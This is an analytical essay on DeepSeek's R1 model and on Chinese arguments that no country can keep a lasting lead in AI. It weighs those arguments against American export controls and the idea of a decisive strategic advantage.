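# DeepSeek and the Chinese argument that no country can monopolize the lead in AI

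## What DeepSeek released and which American idea it was said to refute

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company based in Hangzhou that builds large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that scored close to a leading American model in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and let anyone download it for free. A week later, American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value as investors sold their shares. Chinese officials, scholars and engineers, along with some Western commentators, took the episode as a sign that no country can keep the lead in AI to itself. If they are right, that weakens the case for an influential idea in Washington that AI may soon become so powerful that the first country to build it could dominate all the others.

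A large language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a passage. Later rounds of training use worked examples, or reward the model for correct answers (reinforcement learning), to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference. Training and inference both use specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, and the processing power these chips supply is called compute. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence institute, explains that models perform better as their size, training data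 and compute grow. Developers call this regularity scaling laws, and it is why they buy so much compute.

OpenAI and most of its American rivals keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weights models publish the weights, so anyone can run the models on their own machines and alter them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) points out that DeepSeek did not release its training data, so R1 is not open source in the strict sense, although most Chinese statements use "open source" for releases of this kind. DeepSeek also gave six smaller models some of R1's reasoning ability through distillation, a cheap way to transfer skill by training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 29 January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models,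 and had done so improperly.

The export controls are American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loophole in the first version. The rules of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept the processing power the same, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 chips to China until the government closed the loophole in October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained on H800s.

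### From a hedge fund to the top of the App Store

DeepSeek's parent is a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, a fact left out of accounts that portray DeepSeek as a poor upstart. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, which trades by algorithm, in 2015. Firms in that business compete over billionths of a second and often build their own data centres. By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many, all of them large technology firms. So when Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its stated goal, it had chips, money and engineers used to making hardware run faster.

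In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general chatbot model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes most of the cost of developing a model. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes how its engineers started from V3 and used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model. It released R1 under the MIT License, one of the most permissive software licenses, and invited users to "distill & commercialize freely".

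CSIS took DeepSeek's achievement seriously but did not share the panic about it. It judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and noted that researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results. The cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling for years, so a cheaper model was to be expected. But CSIS was surprised that it came from a Chinese laboratory whose team had trained almost entirely in China.

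By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day, a loss of nearly $600 billion according to Mercer and colleagues and of more than $600 billion according to CSIS. RUSI puts the one-day loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion, and says investors concluded that competitive models needed less compute than they had assumed and that American companies faced stiffer Chinese competition. Both are worries about future profits. Nvidia's share price is fair evidence of the sales investors expected, but it doesn't reliably show which country will have the best AI in five years. Prices had partly recovered by the end of the week, according to Froman (2025) in *DeepSeek*, a collection of reactions from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute.

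Some commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that convinced Americans they had fallen behind in space. RUSI rejected the label because little suggested that China was overtaking the United States in advanced AI. But China could challenge the idea that R1 was said to refute without taking the lead, perhaps just by staying close.

### The idea of a decisive lead

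That idea starts with a developer building AGI, possibly within a decade. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a high one, requiring an AI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Many copies of the system then do AI research. Better AI designs still better AI, and technical progress speeds up enormously, in a process called an intelligence explosion. A country that controls such systems while its rivals have none pulls ahead in technology, then in wealth, and then in arms.

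The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. The term for its political result, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A country with the best AI, the richest economy and the strongest army would still fall short if others could hold out against it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), says that to gain such an advantage over another nuclear power, the leader's AI would have to destroy that power's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

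Early readers of the book saw that one project's chance of getting far ahead depends on how fast AI improves. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the relevant chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would hold only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. But if AI research capacity abruptly became the most valuable thing in the economy, Christiano thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The blogger pimpale applies the same point to present-day systems in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Bostrom's generation could imagine an AI going from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Because language models take a long time to train, pimpale expects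 this to take months or years, during which several projects may be advancing at once with none far ahead.

A philosopher's term got into American policy partly through the people who shaped that policy. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, starts its account in 2021, when a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 chip rules, had worked for that commission and had also researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. According to the article, fear that another country would reach AGI first and gain irreversible dominance partly drove the rules.

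It is hard to confirm from the public record that AGI was a motive for the October 2022 chip rules. Three weeks before they came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2022), announced the change of doctrine behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it would now keep "as large of a lead as possible". He said such technologies were important to the economy and the armed forces, and did not mention AGI. The AGI motive is easier to believe after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By Transformer's account, the phrases "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" then caught on among policy people, and officials came to see chips as the chokepoint for slowing China down. This account also needs some caution,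 because the article is an attack on the race story and its publisher discloses that its main funder also financed two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking.

By 2024 people were stating the idea openly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to scale up quickly while denying rivals the chips. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first its top recommendation, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Such thinking continued after R1's release. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), treated an AI monopoly as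 a serious enough prospect that rival states would sabotage any project that came near one.

The Trump administration still talks about an AI race, but it relies less on the reasoning that originally supported the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips abroad can be a way to win.

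In the disagreement over chip sales, the decisive-advantage idea strengthens the case for export controls. Controls rarely stop a large country permanently. Michael Horowitz, one of the fellows in Froman's collection, wrote that they "generally just buy you time". In an ordinary technological rivalry, a year's delay gains roughly a year of better products and weapons, and the government has to weigh that against lost sales and the added incentive for China to make its own chips. If the first country to reach AGI may dominate the rest for good, a year's delay could outweigh almost any such drawbacks.

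### Prediction, norm and strategic conclusion

People who cite R1 against this idea often slide between three different claims.

The prediction is that no country can keep a lead in AI for long. It concerns costs, copying and the distance between the best models, so measurement can largely settle it. Horowitz made a careful version of it in the week of the market fall, writing that "first-mover advantages for this generation of AI models may be limited". The limit to "this generation" matters because R1 showed only that a follower in early 2025 could come close to the leader's public models, with help from published methods and perhaps from the leader's own outputs. It did not show that followers will always manage this, and it gave little information about models that American companies had not released.

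The norm is that no country should monopolize AI, and benchmark scores are not evidence for or against it. People can hold the norm while believing that a monopoly is possible. The norm is more urgent if they are right, since nobody needs a rule against something that cannot happen. Accepting the prediction that no country can monopolize AI also doesn't require welcoming the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors because they expect such capabilities to spread. DeepSeek's publication of its weights fits the norm, but it also fits a young company's wish for users, recruits and fame, so the licence alone is not evidence that DeepSeek acted on principle.

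The strategic conclusion is that being first to AGI would not give a country lasting dominance. This conclusion needs two premises beyond the prediction, though people tend to treat it as the same claim. The first is that leads will stay short once AI speeds up AI research, and the second is that a short lead leaves too little time to do anything irreversible. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept everything R1 demonstrated and still reject both premises. The conclusion could also be true even if the prediction were false. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a country might lead in AI for decades without being able to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

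Rush Doshi, another fellow Froman consulted, described a camp he called "the hypers", who believed that DeepSeek had either obtained restricted chips or innovated around the restrictions, that AI was therefore "a commodity without a moat", and that export controls were a mistake. They went from a fact about one company to a general prediction and then to a policy, without saying whether time matters more as AGI approaches. Doshi thought that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in enforcement, and that the full facts might equally support tighter controls.

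## The Chinese case that an AI lead cannot be kept

Six months before R1 came out, Liang Wenfeng was already arguing that nobody can keep a lead in AI. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2 and published its design, which cut one of the main demands on memory to between 5% and 13% of the usual level. V2 cost about a seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices to compete. That July a Chinese business journalist asked Liang what would protect his company once rivals copied its work. According to the English translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race* (2024), Liang replied that with disruptive technologies "moats created by closed source are temporary". He said that even OpenAI's secrecy could not prevent others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's own protection lay in its staff and the know-how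 they built up together.

Liang was talking about companies, not countries. A moat is whatever protects a firm's profits from competitors. He qualified his answer a few minutes later, saying that technology has no secrets, "but replication requires time and cost". A competitor could in theory work out everything in Nvidia's chips, for example, but would need so long to build a team and catch up with the next generation that Nvidia's moat "remains quite wide". Liang thought the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to data. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

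Liang believed that secrecy fails quickly but that a lead in hardware lasts, so the line about moats gives only half of his view. He also thought that catching up by imitation was not enough. He told the journalist that people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

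### From a company's moat to a country's lead

A country that leads in AI can try to stay ahead by keeping its methods secret, denying rivals chips, and controlling who may use its finished models. In the strongest version of the Chinese argument, all three fail, and trying harder only gives rivals more reason to become self-sufficient. This version combines points made by different people and is stronger than the case most of them made individually.

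The first argument is that AI advances can be copied. A developer who knows that a method works can skip most of the failed experiments that its inventor had to run. OpenAI did not disclose the details of o1's training when it first showed the model in September 2024, but R1 still came close to matching it four months later. Liang's remark about moats applies to this case. In late 2025, an opinion writer for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, extended the argument to AGI. The writer expected AGI to need another five to ten years of major breakthroughs, and thought that a breakthrough by either China or the United States would give the other valuable confirmation or warning. On this view, the first developer to reach AGI would also show everyone else that it is possible and roughly which methods to try.

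Chinese commentators also argue that efficiency can make up for missing chips. Wu (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, called this using software to compensate for hardware in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, and argued that low-cost training and inference had broken the monopoly on high-end computing power. One of the techniques behind the savings, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each fragment of text, so a very large model takes no more computation to run than a much smaller one. In Global Times' *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap* (2025), Ding Gang, a senior editor at the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, compared restricting hardware to damming a main river and ignoring countless small streams.

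These writers tended to leave out where DeepSeek's hardware came from. Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* (2025), a review of Chinese commentary by Tye Graham and P. W. Singer, pointed out that Chinese state media did not mention the Nvidia H800s on which DeepSeek trained, or the large stock of Nvidia chips it had probably used earlier. DeepSeek's success with good American chips did not show that a Chinese company could do without them. *AI大模型之战* (2025), in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, was in a way more candid. It argued that the American barriers were crumbling because Washington could not completely stop the flow of hardware and could do even less about gains in algorithmic efficiency. Better enforcement of American rules could weaken the first of these reasons.

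Open weights are the strongest part of the case. Once people around the world have copied a model onto their own machines, no government can withdraw it, and Wu described spreading models through open source as central to DeepSeek's method. A Chinese policy brief of 1 April 2025, posted on a website of the Commerce Ministry, credited DeepSeek with opening a "second path" for developing large models and urged the government to use open source to make access to AI more equal. But only released models are protected from withdrawal, and most American companies keep their best weights secret. Open weights therefore set a minimum for what everyone can have, which may be well below the frontier.

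Finally, some Chinese commentators argue that blockades make the blocked country more inventive. *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (Global Times, 2025) calls this the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few key technologies. The article concludes that attempts to monopolize technology are doomed, and adds that other countries could copy what DeepSeek did. Sanctions could plausibly spur innovation, because engineers who are short of chips have to economise, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, went further and said that the sanctions had "failed to block China's progress", Defense One reported.

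It is hard to know whether the sanctions helped, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. Liang, who was in the best position to judge, described the bans as a problem and never as a stimulus. Global Times' editors, citing the American economist Tyler Cowen, accepted that the chip ban had delayed China's access to hardware.

Yu (2025), in *China Learns to Play America’s Tech Game*, argued most directly that innovation "cannot be monopolized by a single country", because talent and capital move around the world and make barriers less and less effective. Yu, a senior fellow at the research institute of China Construction Bank, thought that China had moved from following the leaders to keeping pace with them. The article's technical evidence deserves some caution, because Yu wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model has 6.85 trillion parameters, or weights,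 which is about ten times the actual number.

The prediction that no one can keep a lead in AI is ambiguous. It may mean that any particular capability soon becomes common, or that no country stays ahead for long. Copying, efficiency and open weights are good reasons to believe the first claim, but they give little support to the second. If Chinese laboratories need six months to match each American advance, American laboratories will be the only ones with each advance for just six months, but they can still be ahead the whole time. For China to take the lead, or for the lead to pass regularly between countries, followers would also have to make their own discoveries, which is why Liang worried about originality.

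### An engineer answers Amodei

Soon after R1's release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that played down DeepSeek's achievement and defended the export controls. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, an article in a technology policy newsletter, describes the reaction among AI engineers, product managers and investors in private groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Many thought Amodei was partly right but selective and rather small-minded. One wrote that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own shine brighter. Another cited research from the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggesting that most leading models, apart from Claude and Gemini, showed heavy signs of distillation, so DeepSeek would hardly be alone if it had learned from a competitor. An anonymous engineer then wrote a full rebuttal, which circulated widely.

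He began by playing down DeepSeek's achievement. It was no Chinese miracle, he wrote, and any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have reached the same level in 2024 or 2025. Everyone in the field could see the path, which was to lower costs, build larger models, and then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. DeepSeek got there first. He said it had pushed existing techniques to their limit but had produced no new mathematics and no new framework for AI. Besides mixture of experts, he listed key-value caching, which stores intermediate results so that the model need not recompute them for every new word; reinforcement learning from human ratings of a model's answers; and training models to write out their reasoning step by step.

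This modesty helps his argument. He saw R1 as an ordinary result that any capable team could have reached, so he could treat it as evidence about the whole field rather than about one company. He answered OpenAI's complaint about distillation in the same way. Even with no access to OpenAI's data, he argued, DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero, because AI developers everywhere draw on open papers, shared code and common engineering practice. R1-Zero is a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. But the same modesty also weakens his argument. The engineer credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with pursuing the fundamental breakthroughs that DeepSeek had not made, which implies that some labs lead and others follow.

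He conceded that export controls made it harder for Chinese teams to get the best chips and might delay some breakthroughs. In the long run, though, he thought capital markets, supply chains and China's own hardware would make it impossible to seal off the field. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, "where one country can block development", and said it was more like energy, semiconductors and cloud computing, where competition gradually comes to depend on who has the infrastructure.

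The comparison with electricity works best for everyday use. A country whose power stations are a few years behind the best still gets nearly all the benefits of electricity, and being first to build them gave no country power over the rest. If AI is like that, a lag of a few months is only a commercial nuisance. His other examples support his argument less, because infrastructure industries can be very concentrated. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, which is the only reason the export controls can work, and three American companies hold most of the cloud computing market. Nuclear weapons were a poor choice of contrast, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima despite American secrecy.

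In his essay, Amodei expected access to millions of advanced chips to matter most in 2026 and 2027. As the engineer summarised it, Amodei believed that if China could not get them, the United States would establish a self-reinforcing AI "unipolarity", and that if China could, the two countries would face a long arms race. The engineer replied that the spread of AI was irreversible in either case, though controls might change its pace. In the engineer's view, the United States would not monopolize AI, China would not be shut out, and Europe, Japan and India would not be left behind.

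That doesn't answer Amodei. The engineer's own wording allows for a world that stays unipolar, in which everyone's AI keeps improving but America's improves faster. Pace matters most to anyone who expects AI to start improving itself. The engineer made a good case that capabilities will spread, but he more or less took for granted the strategic conclusion that nobody can turn an early lead into lasting dominance.

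### Two scholars and the rest of the world

Chinese academics have been more interested in how the spread of AI affects world politics. Qi (2025), in *DeepSeek: A Seed for Technological Equity and a Multipolar World*, claimed that DeepSeek had broken the American monopoly and was helping to create a world with many centres of AI. Qi is a professor at the Center for Strategic Studies of the National Defense University, the top academic institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and wrote the commentary after a month as a visiting fellow at a school of international studies in Singapore. The commentary is about downloads, partnerships and "AI equity", with almost nothing about war. Qi cited India, which accounted for 15.6% of downloads in the first 18 days after R1's release, and trials in Brazil, Vietnam and Nigeria as signs that most of the world welcomed a Chinese alternative.

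This evidence is thin. Qi compared the cost of V3's final training run alone, $5.58 million, with the billions that American companies spend. The commentary quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the political scientist Joseph Nye and Liang Wenfeng, all agreeing with its thesis, but gives no source for any of the quotations. Qi also asked Grok 3, an American chatbot, for a forecast, and it predicted a world with two AI powers, the United States and China. When Qi then asked what would happen if China put cooperation with most other countries ahead of confronting the United States, it predicted many centres. These forecasts carry little authority because they changed with the question. The first also fits Qi's evidence better, because countries that download a Chinese model have gained a second supplier without becoming AI powers themselves.

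Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials at China's planning and foreign ministries, made a tougher argument in September 2025. In *China's AI Strategy*, he wrote that the Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality. They hope that a general model will suddenly achieve enlightenment, pass the "singularity" and crush every rival, and they fear that China may get there first. Di thought that AI might keep approaching this goal without ever reaching it, and that the American investment boom would then collapse. China, meanwhile, was putting AI to work in mines, ports, hospitals and factories and earning revenue from customers.

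Di borrowed Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" for the contest abroad. In this strategy, free Chinese models frustrate American attempts at monopoly and win other countries' developers over to the Chinese side. Di argued that the outcome depends on who can draw data and cash from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States, and that Beijing should therefore use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to win these markets early, "even at a loss if necessary".

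This supports a strategic conclusion, but it hardly supports the claim that leads cannot last. Di wants China to win, and the plan assumes that whoever captures the world's users first will gather more data, improve faster and stay ahead. That is a theory of first-mover advantage in which the advantage comes from winning customers rather than from reaching AGI first. Giving the models away also creates a difficulty, because a hospital in Nairobi that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers sends neither data nor money to China. The cars, robots and diagnostic systems that Di also wants to export could bring in both, but American companies can sell such products too.

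Di admitted that the United States was still slightly ahead in AI and that the emigration of China's best mathematicians and AI researchers might decide the whole contest. State editorials usually left out such weaknesses. The essay's optimism elsewhere rests on weaker evidence. Di attributed DeepSeek's algorithmic success partly to an inborn Chinese talent for mathematics, citing photographs of Olympiad winners and AI teams in support. Di's scepticism about American AI relied on reports that some firms wrote code less efficiently with AI than without it, an argument that is much less convincing now.

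Di is not alone in China in doubting the singularity. Lu (2026), of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, observed in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu described the Chinese approach as treating general AI as a capability to build into the whole economy, where Americans see a single end-point. If there is no single end-point, no country can win by reaching it first. This is a separate argument that being first doesn't matter, and it doesn't depend on DeepSeek or open weights, though it does require Di and Lu to be right about how AI will develop. Lu conceded that the Chinese path makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. Beijing's attitude may also be shifting. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, found AGI moving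 up the government's list of priorities, though it was not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

### What military writers say about AGI

Few Chinese military writers apply the argument to AGI, and those who come closest are much less relaxed. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, ran *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article by two members of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general who had designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu agreed that the technology will spread. They wrote that AGI, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, has a low threshold for use and is "particularly prone to proliferation".

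From there, they reached the opposite conclusion to the engineer's. They expected technological gaps between countries to lead some armies to field AGI weapons before the weapons were ready. Such weapons would be strong in attack and hard to defend against, so the best defence might be to strike first. If the opponents were unequal, the weaker side might get no chance to act. Rong and Hu ended by urging readers to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". They evidently believed that AGI would reach many countries, but that a lead could still last long enough to be fatal to a country that was behind.

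The article does not seem to have started a debate. Its English translator, who published it on the online forum LessWrong, found no visible follow-up and noted that military discussion in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes dozens of PLA procurement notices over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and a series of papers by military researchers on using the models in drones, command posts and electronic warfare. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and related institutes praised DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and so can run on Huawei's weaker chips. They valued this as technological sovereignty, meaning that the United States could not cut off the supply.

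Chinese officers do use the efficiency premise, but for the narrower purpose of getting adequate AI from chips that China can make itself. The papers that Cheung and Lau describe do not discuss whether the best American AI might one day be decisive. Researchers at a PLA army academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, while the smaller V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes recommended over-aggressive targeting. Xu Bingjun, of the state-affiliated Liaowang Institute, was more enthusiastic because of DeepSeek's low cost and battlefield speed, and called it a "paradigm shift in military AI" in a passage that Defense One quoted.

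Chinese strategy scholars discussed the spread of military AI before DeepSeek was famous, and they disagree about its consequences. Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, wrote that AI is easy to spread and hard to trace, and expected this to weaken nuclear deterrence. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, feared that American military AI could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They wanted China to strengthen its own AI-equipped forces considerably and to work for international rules. Neither pair assumed that an American advantage would fade by itself.

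The oldest and calmest view is that of Jia and Wang (2020). In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, they expected AI to make conventional forces faster, cheaper to equip and harder to destroy, without upsetting the balance that rests on nuclear deterrence. On this view, no lead in AI could be decisive between nuclear powers, whether or not it lasted. But they were writing two years before ChatGPT, about neural networks as tools that process data by explicit rules. It is much harder to rule out that a lead in AGI would be decisive.

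### The official line from Wang Yi to Xi Jinping

Chinese officials first made this argument as something close to a prediction. On 7 March 2025 a journalist from the state broadcaster CGTN asked the foreign minister, Wang Yi, about DeepSeek and scientific competition with the United States. According to the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), Wang placed DeepSeek in a line of national achievements that started with the atomic bomb, missiles and satellites. He said outsiders had always tried to hold China back, but "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He then said that science and technology should not be used to put up an iron curtain, because they are wealth that everyone should share.

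Wang and the engineer draw opposite lessons from the atomic bomb. Wang took it as proof that a determined country will succeed despite every obstacle, and this is the better reading of the history. But China tested its first bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States. Wang gave no date for his prediction, so even a very late breakthrough would confirm it, but the date matters most for judging whether a lead in AI could be decisive.

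By the summer of 2026, the prediction that an AI lead cannot be kept had largely disappeared from the main official statements. On 5 June, responding to Western talk of a race between China and the United States, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and ..." (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). This is purely a claim about what should happen. Taken literally, it rules out a Chinese-American duopoly as much as an American monopoly.

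Three days later He Yin, a commentator for People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, repeated in *China committed to open-source development for greater innovation, shared gains* (2026) that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to the commentary, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads of large models on a leading international platform, and in 2025 Chinese open models overtook American ones in worldwide downloads for the first time. These figures are good evidence that people around the world want free Chinese models. But downloads measure popularity, and a model can be very popular because it is free and good enough, even if better ones are available to anyone who pays.

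Xi Jinping gave the norm its most prominent statement on 17 July, in the opening speech of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that the development of AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called for open source and sharing, objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. He did not mention AGI or claim that a monopoly was impossible.

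If anything, Xi and He Yin assumed that exclusion works. Xi asked how AI could serve everyone "when the divide keeps widening", and warned against creating new historical injustice. He Yin wrote that the technology gap grows when countries build technological barriers. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's confidence that blockades bring breakthroughs. Beijing also complains regularly about the export controls, which it would have little reason to do if it really thought they were speeding up its industry.

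The two positions are consistent if blockades fail against China but succeed against smaller countries. China has the engineers, money and factories to work around them, while Cambodia or Kazakhstan has to take what others offer. This belief is reasonable, and much of the Chinese evidence supports it. Global Times' editors placed China and the United States together at the forefront, and Di wrote that everyone else trailed far behind. But if there are two leaders, most countries can choose between suppliers and still depend as much as before on another country's AI.

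Some observers took the speech as a statement of intent. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". The article also describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed with China just before the conference. A policy of preventing an American monopoly makes sense only if Beijing thinks one could happen without its efforts.

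China's efforts depend heavily on companies that give their models away, and they may not keep doing so. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum in which specialists discuss the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took Xi's words as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source. She thought its appeal went beyond sharing, because it could also make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also described growing doubts about whether the companies could keep releasing open models, since frontier models are expensive to train and more dangerous to release as they improve. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentioned press reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but new models would need Beijing's permission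 to be released abroad.

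## Chinese voices who say the American lead is real

Within weeks of R1's release, Zheng Yongnian, a prominent adviser to Beijing, warned that "excessive nationalism" about it would hurt China in the technological competition ahead. Zheng is dean of the public policy school at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. According to The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*, he wrote in February 2025 that DeepSeek deserved its praise but that the United States still led in AI overall. "We need to be clear what DeepSeek has not changed," he added, saying that China still could not make advanced chips and that its data was worse than America's.

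Zheng thought American companies could draw on data from all over the world. China had plenty of data, but it was "isolated", because the country's internet is not very open and companies, government departments and regions find it hard to combine what they hold. He also blamed overregulation for driving AI talent abroad. The Cyberspace Administration has to test and approve every generative AI product before the public can use it. China created these obstacles itself, unlike the foreign ones that Wang Yi and the state newspapers described, and they would remain even if Washington lifted the export controls.

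Zheng agreed with DeepSeek's admirers about open source and wanted to make it national policy. He wanted this because many Chinese companies had built products on Western open-source software and then kept the results secret, which he expected to leave them behind in the long run. He valued open source as a way for China, which was still behind, to catch up.

### Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors

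The most detailed Chinese account of the gap comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In May 2026 he spoke online for nearly four hours to investors in the company's first outside funding round. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion of Liang's own money. In July a text of the meeting spread across Chinese social media.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the text is genuine. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published it, noted that the file gave the date as 20 May, that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, and that names and numbers might be wrong. Huxiu had not heard the recording. The best evidence that the text is genuine is a report in the newspaper National Business Daily. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the text. Liang's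 reaction also suggests that it is genuine. DeepSeek suspended a second funding round that month, partly because online reports of his comments had frustrated him, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The substance is probably authentic, though any single figure could be a transcription error.

Liang gave several estimates of the lag. In an edited version of his remarks from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he said that "we" might be 12 months behind the United States, or 12 to 18, or 6 to 12. He then summed it up as two years behind on a twentieth of the computing power, but quickly revised that to one to two years. He did not say which models he was comparing. These are a well-placed person's impressions rather than measurements, but most of them are much longer than the four months between OpenAI's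 o1 and R1.

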